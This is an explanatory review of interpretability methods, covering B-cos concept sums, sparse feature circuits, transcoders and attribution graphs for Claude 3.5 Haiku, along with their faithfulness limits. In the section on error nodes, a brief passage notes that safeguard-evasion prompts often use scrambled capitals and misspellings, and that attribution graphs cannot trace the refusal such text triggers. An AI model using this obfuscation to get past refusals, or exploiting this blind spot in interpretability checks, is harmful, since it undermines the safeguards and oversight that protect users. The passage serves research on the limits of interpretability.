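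To illustrate the second cause, suppose a layer produces (10, 1) for one image and (10, −1) for another. An ordinary SAE can subtract the average, (10, 0), and use one concept for each image. An SAE without biases needs an extra concept with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 10 on both images.

This concept can dominate an explanation without distinguishing one image from another. If the class has weights (0.3, 1) and the readout is linear, the logits are 4 and 2, and the extra concept contributes 3 to each. The sum now includes, as a concept's contribution, a constant that would otherwise have been outside it. Subtracting each concept's average contribution over many images would show what is unusual about a particular image.

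### A basketball picture classified as volleyball

Because all classes share one dictionary, FaCT can show which concepts two classes have in common. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give the example of a basketball photograph that DenseNet-121 classified as volleyball. Four concepts contributed to both logits. They seem to represent balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs. A fifth concept contributed only to volleyball, and a sixth only to basketball.

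CRAFT's explanation of the same kind of error in ResNet-50 is harder to use. Its concept lists for the two classes both include what looks like a sports hall floor, but the method doesn't show whether these are the same concept.

The shared concepts explain why both classes had high logits. To explain why volleyball won, we need the difference between the two logits. This difference is also an exact sum, and it depends only on concepts that contribute more to one class than to the other. We could test this explanation directly by removing the volleyball concept and checking whether the answer changes to basketball.

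The percentages in this example are shares of the positive contributions only. If three concepts contribute 6, 4 and −5, the logit is 5. The first concept accounts for 60% of the positive contributions but 120% of the logit.

### What exact sums do and don't determine

The B-cos unit from earlier, with B = 2, ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), shows the limits of completeness. We can treat its two inputs as two concepts, one with direction (1, 0) and activation 3, and the other with direction (0, 1) and activation 4. When the first input is positive, the unit computes x₁²/‖x‖, so here its output is 1.8 and its slopes with respect to the two inputs are 0.984 and −0.288. The table compares four ways of scoring the inputs, with zero as the baseline.

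| Method | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 1.800 | 0 | 1.800 |
| Gradient × input | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.800 |
| Shapley value | 2.400 | −0.600 | 1.800 |
| Ablation | 1.800 | −1.200 | 0.600 |

The first three methods all account for the whole output but don't all give the second input the same score, so completeness can't determine which division is right. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient × input here because the slopes are constant along the straight path from zero.

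The B-cos sum doesn't predict the effect of an ablation either. The second input contributes 0 to the sum, yet setting it to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3. The second input turns x away from the weight vector, which lowers the cosine factor from 1 to 0.6. The B-cos sum treats this factor as fixed, so it attributes none of the reduction to the second input.

Even the sign of a contribution can mislead. If we turn the weights slightly, to (0.995, 0.1), the output is 2.29 and the contributions are 2.02 and 0.27. The second input's contribution is positive, but removing that input raises the output to 2.97.

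Attention has the same effect. In the earlier example with spilled pills, the attention weight depended on both the floor and the pills, and the value came from the pills alone. Holding the attention weight fixed attributes the whole output of 1 to the pills and nothing to the floor, even though the attention weight and the output would both be 0 without the floor's signal.

When a final linear layer follows the SAE, a concept's contribution equals the effect of removing it. This isn't generally true in FaCT, even at the last block, because B-cos networks replace the final linear layer too. Contributions in FaCT therefore describe how the network computed a particular logit, and measuring the effect of removing a concept still requires removing it and rerunning the network.

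As Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) point out in *B-cos GNNs*, ReLU networks can also be rewritten to give exact sums, but their weights for a given input don't generally line up with the patterns in it. The case for the B-cos division therefore rests on how well B-cos weights line up with those patterns and on tests such as deletion. Exactness is still useful in practice because it leaves nothing unassigned, doesn't require researchers to choose a path or sample combinations of concepts, and lets them compare a contribution directly between classes.

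### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

The sums describe the network with the SAE inserted. Later layers never receive the reconstruction error, so FaCT's logits don't depend on it and the explanation needs no error term. The original B-cos network used the information in that error, but FaCT doesn't explain what the network used it for.

In the earlier toy example, the SAE's reconstruction lowers one class's logit from 7 to 2. In a network with this SAE built in, the contributions would add up to 2, and the explanation would not show that 5 units of evidence are missing. An accuracy loss under 3% shows that, on average, such errors rarely make the network's answer wrong, but finding out how often they change individual logits would require comparing the networks with and without the SAE on the same images.

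The pixel sums are less affected. The SAE's encoder reads the original activation, so with a single SAE, the map accounts for everything that went into the concept's activation.

Exact sums also don't make the dictionary unique. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size that allowed different numbers of active concepts. The dictionaries' similarity score was 0.76 at an early layer of DenseNet-121 and 0.70 at a late one. Many concepts therefore reappeared across dictionaries, but the contributions in any one explanation are still specific to the dictionary used.

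Parchami-Araghi and colleagues state that a faithful explanation need not be interpretable. Some of FaCT's concepts got low ratings in the user study, and it is unknown whether a network without such concepts could be as accurate. The researchers suggest training the network and the SAE together, with a penalty that favours interpretable concepts. Joint training might also reduce the reconstruction problem, since the later layers would learn to work with the SAE's output rather than the original activations used to train them in the current version.

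### B-cos models for graphs and language

At first, researchers had to train B-cos networks from scratch. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to convert existing networks, which makes the approach more practical for large models. Later work has applied B-cos layers to other kinds of data, but without SAEs, so the contributions come from parts of the input, not from concepts.

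Groß and colleagues built B-cos networks for graphs, such as molecules in which each atom is a node. The output is an exact sum over nodes if the network combines information from neighbouring nodes by adding it up. One of their tests uses molecules with a benzene ring that carries two halogen atoms. The nine classes depend on which halogen it is and where the two atoms sit, so the evidence is exactly eight atoms, the ring's six carbons and the two halogens.

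A network needs both kinds of information to distinguish all nine classes. The known atoms are therefore a better standard than the outline of an object in a photograph, where the background may also reveal the class. Across the benchmarks, the B-cos explanations matched the known evidence better than integrated gradients and two methods designed for graphs, with small losses in accuracy.

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) converts pretrained language models by removing every bias, replacing the linear layers and then fine-tuning. Each token's contribution is the dot product of its embedding with the weights for that text. On a token deletion test, these contributions scored 14.6 points higher on average than the best methods for ordinary models. But the two sets of explanations describe different models, and if a model relies on fewer words, deleting them may change its output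 more, however good its explanations are.

The conversion lowered accuracy on film reviews from 94.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 89.9%, though extra pretraining after the conversion raised it to 91.8%. A high B also made one model rely more on misleading cues. In a dataset for detecting hate speech, 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" were labelled as toxic. An ordinary model classified 53% of them as toxic, compared with 57% for a B-cos model with B = 1.5 and 74% for one with B = 2.5. Designing a model to be easier to explain can therefore make its behaviour worse, even if the explanations make the problem easier to notice.

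Wang and colleagues also converted two models that generate text, GPT-2 and a Llama-3.2 model. They tested whether the explanations ranked the right words first as evidence, both on BLiMP, a set of grammar tests, and on completing sentences about Mary and John. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right words, so it is 1 if they always come first and 0.5 if they always come second.

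| Method | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, names | Llama-3.2, grammar | Llama-3.2, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Removing each token | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| ALTI-Logit, a method for transformers | 0.74 | 1.00 | – | – |
| B-cos contributions | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The B-cos contributions did best, but on GPT-2 they were only slightly ahead of ALTI-Logit, which works on the ordinary model. The test also assumes that the models use the evidence that people consider correct.

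Wang and colleagues found that the contributions are less reliable within phrases. In a review that contains "not good", the two words together usually get a negative score for positive sentiment, as they should. The score for "good" alone is positive in some reviews and negative in others, even when the overall sentiment is the same.

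## Tracing from input tokens through features to logits in language models

Circuit tracing builds a graph of how a language model's concepts, usually called "features" in papers on the method, affect one another on a particular prompt. The graph runs from the input tokens to the logits, so it covers both the link from input to concepts and the link from concepts to logits. Unlike B-cos methods, which change the network to make contributions add up, circuit tracing leaves the model's weights unchanged.

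### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) builds graphs of this kind for Pythia-70M, a very small research model. It trains SAEs on the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream of each layer. An activation equals its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error, so the paper can rewrite the model as a network of concepts and error terms without changing what the model computes. Each node is one concept or error term at one token position.

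To find the nodes that matter, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", using a measure m of the model's output. Here m is log P(are) − log P(is). A node's effect is the change in m when the node alone takes its value from the other prompt:

effect of node a = m(first prompt, with a from the second prompt) − m(first prompt)

Running the model separately for every node would take too long, so they estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients. Attribution patching needs less computation and was accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They kept the nodes with large effects and estimated the connections between them in a similar way.

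They then tested these circuits on subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. To check whether the chosen nodes suffice, they set every node outside the circuit C to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3 for the circuit, the score is 0.75. They measured it only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier nodes tend to handle specific words, and the test sentences used different words.

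SAE circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. However, the comparison favours the SAE circuits, because a single error node is a whole vector and can carry a lot of information. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuits' performance dropped severely. Removing the error nodes from the attention and feed-forward outputs reduced performance less.

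The gap may also depend on which neurons researchers compare. Marks and colleagues used the individual numbers in each layer's output vectors as neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead uses activations inside the feed-forward layers and a better attribution method, and finds neuron circuits about as sparse and faithful as SAE circuits.

A second test checks whether the circuit left out anything the model needs. It replaces the nodes inside the circuit with their average values and leaves the others alone, so a score near 0 means that the rest of the model cannot do the task. Averaging only a few concept nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error term intact. This is better evidence for the concepts than the first test, because the error terms could not make up for the loss of those nodes. Marks and colleagues call this test "completeness",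 but they do not mean that contributions add up.

The circuits that people can read explain much less. An 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" had a faithfulness of only 0.21. In this circuit, some concepts detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others carry this information past the end of the clause, and others promote the matching verb form.

Even an incomplete circuit can be useful for editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data where gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then looked through the classifier's circuit and removed the concepts that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining.

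### Transcoders and replacement models

An SAE describes what an activation contains, not what the next layer does with it. Between the SAE concepts of neighbouring layers there is a feed-forward layer, or MLP, whose neurons respond nonlinearly. A transcoder, as mentioned earlier, imitates this layer:

SAE: x → concepts → x̂ ≈ x

transcoder: x → concepts → ŷ ≈ MLP(x)

The transcoder's concepts replace the neurons, so researchers no longer have to approximate an effect that passes through the neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

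Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each concept reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is therefore

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} a_k D_{k→ℓ}

where a_k holds the concept activations at layer k and D_{k→ℓ} holds the directions they write at layer ℓ. A single concept can then stand for something that many layers repeat. The team at Anthropic trained up to 10 million concepts for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

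Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original's prediction was correct but less than 80% confident, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. Errors still build up, because each layer receives the imperfect output of earlier layers.

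To explain a particular prompt, they therefore build a "local replacement model", which makes three adjustments:

- It keeps the attention weights from the original model's run on that prompt.
- It keeps the scales that the normalisation layers divided by.
- It adds the transcoder's error back at every layer and token position, as a constant.

The local version reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly, but this is not evidence that the concepts are right. The match would be exact even with a poor transcoder, because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder misses.

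### Edges that add up

An attribution graph shows the local replacement model as nodes and edges. The nodes are token embeddings, active concepts, error terms and logits. With attention and normalisation frozen, the direct effect of one node on another is linear, and the edge from a source concept s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and w_{s→t} is the change in the target's input per unit of that activation. w_{s→t} includes every direct route from source to target, through the residual stream and attention heads. The edges into a concept add up to its activation if their sum exceeds the concept's threshold.

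In this toy graph, the token "Dallas" activates a "Texas" concept, which raises the logit of "Austin":

| Source | Target | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" token | "Texas" concept | 3.0 |
| Error term | "Texas" concept | 1.0 |
| "Texas" concept | "Austin" logit | 2.0 |
| Error term | "Austin" logit | 0.5 |

The concept's activation is 4 and the logit is 2.5. The first two rows show the evidence for the concept, and the third shows its direct contribution to the logit. Both are exact for the local replacement model, but as with B-cos contributions, other divisions could add up to the same totals.

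### Pruning and scoring a graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only the most influential parts of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge, then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its scaled edges, and a node's influence on the logit is the sum over all paths from the node to the logit. In the toy graph, "Dallas" supplies 3/4 of the input to "Texas", which supplies 4/5 of the input to the logit, so the influence of "Dallas" is 0.60. Because the method uses absolute values, two large effects that cancel each other still count as influential.

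By default, the team keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, which usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. Other projects also limit the graph while building it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, traces back from only the 7,500 most influential concept nodes. A fixed threshold doesn't give graphs of similar size. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image generator, concepts in the text stream had smaller full graphs than those in the image stream but larger pruned graphs, because their influence was spread over more nodes.

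Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of error terms. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* gives their definitions:

- **Completeness score:** the share of each node's input that comes from concepts or tokens instead of errors, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the logit more.
- **Replacement score:** the share of the influence on the logit that follows paths from the tokens through concepts alone.

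In the toy graph, the replacement score is 0.60. The completeness score is a weighted average over the logit and "Texas". The logit has weight 1 and gets 80% of its input from a concept. "Texas" has weight 0.8 and gets 75% of its input from a token. The completeness score is therefore (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 = 0.78.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

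| Type of transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| A separate one for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the difference in replacement scores probably comes from the length of the paths. If 20% of the input at each step comes from errors, a path with two steps keeps 64% of the influence and one with four steps keeps 41%. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

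Pruning lowers the scores, because removed nodes then count as errors. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the team reports:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in papers are simpler still, because researchers combine similar concepts by hand into groups called supernodes and leave out many of the others. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these diagrams because these diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring concepts, does score reduced graphs. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's versions of the two scores count only the grouped concepts, so they aren't comparable with scores for full graphs.

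### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a direct association between the two cities.

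The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. On the two-step route, concepts for Dallas activate concepts for Texas, and concepts for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together promote "say Austin" concepts and the "Austin" logit.

To test the graph, the researchers set groups of concepts in the original model to negative multiples of their usual activations. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but not Texas. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

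They also replaced Texas with California in the Dallas prompt, by suppressing the Texas concepts and activating the California concepts from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing of the tests because the graph predicts a specific new answer, which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce.

The changes inside the model are weaker evidence because the intervention fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so some effects between concepts follow directly from the weights used to calculate the edges. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are guaranteed and rely most on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. Setting concepts to zero is often too weak to change the answer, possibly because the concepts capture only part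 of the mechanism. The tests therefore support the order of the steps more than the sizes of the edges.

### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from their own impression and without a fixed criterion, that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they capture only a small part of what the model does.

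Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by ablating every concept in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later concepts. The rank correlation between the graphs' influence scores and these effects was 0.72. Influence scores also predicted how much an ablation changed the model's output better than direct edges or activation strength did. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which concepts matter, at least for interventions like these, which covered only a few layers.

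Predicting the exact result of a change is harder. The team made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, these resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 40%. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. The team froze attention in both models, so the test doesn't include differences that arise when a change alters what the original model attends to.

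### What frozen attention leaves out

When attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why it moved. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" token, but it doesn't show the interesting part of the computation, which is why the model attended to that token.

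Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. An attention head compares the current position, the query, with each earlier position, the key. Its score before softmax is a product of the two activations, so the researchers can replace each activation with a sum of SAE concepts and multiply out:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_i · W v_j) + terms for biases and errors

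Here a_i and b_j are concept activations at the query and key, v_i and v_j are the concepts' directions, and W is the head's weight matrix. If a query concept's activation is 2, a key concept's activation is 3, and their directions interact with strength 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge, so they know which heads need explaining.

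Kamath and colleagues found two steps that lead a model to repeat "Sally" after a second "Aunt". Some attention heads first carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which activates a concept for names of aunts and uncles. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle concept on "Sally", but only where selected heads calculate attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

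This result required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the attention of all other heads was frozen, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that the other heads otherwise compensate for the intervention, as they do in studies of self-repair.

The method also explains how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The original graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model chose it. The new analysis showed that the heads attend to a "correct answer" concept, which is active on the option 1945. Kamath and colleagues confirmed its role by suppressing the concept on that option and adding it to the others.

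This explanation still has gaps. Softmax normalizes attention scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token partly because the others have low scores, and the method doesn't automatically find the concepts responsible for those low scores. The method also relies on SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders. With transcoders, the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two concepts. SAEs limit each edge to one layer of heads, but the edges must then pass through the nonlinear MLPs, which transcoders avoid.

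Other researchers replace attention itself. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lorsa, which breaks attention layers into many sparse components. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* includes both Lorsa components and transcoder concepts in its graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

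Another option is to train the model to use less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this with GPT-2. Over ten graphs, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. These graphs describe the retrained model, not the original GPT-2.

### What error nodes and inactive concepts hide

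An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced backwards stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a malware request written with scrambled capitals and misspelt words. Concepts related to refusal are active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what activated the refusal. The transcoder probably reconstructs such text badly because it is unusual. Attempts to evade a model's safeguards often use text like this, so the method may fail on some of the prompts where an explanation matters most.

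Graphs also leave out inactive concepts, although a concept can matter because something switched it off. Lindsey and colleagues found that concepts for well-known people suppress "can't answer" concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This suppression is part of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the suppressed concepts don't appear in the graph by default. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

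### The same output from a different mechanism

A local replacement model can match the original model's output exactly on one prompt but mispredict how that output would respond to a change. Suppose an MLP computes x² and its transcoder computes x. At x = 2, the MLP outputs 4 and the transcoder outputs 2, so an error term of 2 makes the replacement exact. If x falls to 0, the MLP outputs 0, but the replacement still outputs 2 because its error term is constant.

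A transcoder with no error can have the same problem. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each number in its input. One input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appeared repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder learned a special concept for this input, although the network processes it like any other.

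To see why this misleads, suppose this concept is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds its activation to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated input, it gives the correct output of 1 in each position. But a graph would show all three inputs contributing to every output, while in the original network each output depends only on its own input. If x₁ changes to 0, the original network's second and third outputs remain 1, but this concept's activation falls to 0.

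The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it is lower for one active concept than for three. In the toy network, Olah removed the memorised concept by also training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Olah presents this as a preliminary result and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs these responses.

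Training also encourages cross-layer transcoders to skip steps in the model's computation. Suppose a model takes binary inputs a, b, c and d. Its first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder can instead learn one early concept for each of the four input combinations that satisfy both conditions and write the answer directly into the second layer's output, so the graph shows the model's two-step computation as a single step.

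Anthropic's sparsity penalty encourages this kind of collapse because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a concept writes. Two vectors of length 1 at different layers count as √2 ≈ 1.41 if they belong to one concept, but as 2 if they belong to separate concepts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the collapse in a small model with a known mechanism. It also finds that, in real language models, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different explanations of the same behaviour. Nobody knows the true mechanism in those cases, so the disagreement doesn't show which type is wrong.

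Ameisen and colleagues recognise this risk. On a prompt about countries and capitals, single-layer transcoders showed concepts for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly activating each other, but the cross-layer graph did not. The shorter paths that raise the replacement score can therefore come from leaving out steps that the model performs.

### Training concepts to predict the next layer

Kaneko and colleagues take a different approach to linking layers. Their sparse-to-sparse method trains the concepts at each layer to predict which concepts will be active at the next layer, and how strongly. Training has two phases:

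1. Each layer's concepts learn to predict the next layer's full activation, with 64 concepts active at a time.
2. The limit falls to 32. The last layer learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities, and each earlier layer then learns to predict the concepts of the layer after it, working backwards to the input.

This makes the links between layers more concentrated. In GPT-2 Small, a concept's five strongest links to the next layer carry 49.5% of the total weight, compared with 20.6% for ordinary SAEs. Kaneko and colleagues note that this result is partly circular, because the training directly encourages such links. They therefore rely more on two tests of the model's output, averaged over eight language models:

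| Measure | Sparse-to-sparse | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Output KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| Causal importance (higher is better) | 0.216 | 0.185 |

End-to-end SAEs, the closest competitor, also train on the model's output. One measure is a substitution test that replaces one layer's activation at a time. Another is how much further the output moves from the original after ablating the 1, 2, 4 or 8 most active concepts. Ablating the most active concepts had a larger effect than ablating others with matched activation strength.

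The advantage is small on the first measure and doesn't hold for every model. End-to-end SAEs had lower KL divergence on Pythia-410M and higher causal importance on Pythia-160M. In a separate steering test that compared methods at the same overall change in output, the sparse-to-sparse concepts did best in 15 of 16 model-task combinations.

Neither output measure tests the links. Concepts could preserve the output and have large effects when removed even if the method matched them with the wrong concepts in the next layer. Kaneko and colleagues follow some chains, such as a concept for praise like "excellent performance" that keeps a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17 of GPT-2 Large, but they don't causally trace any concept through the whole model. The links also connect layers at the same token position, so they can't show which earlier words supplied the evidence.
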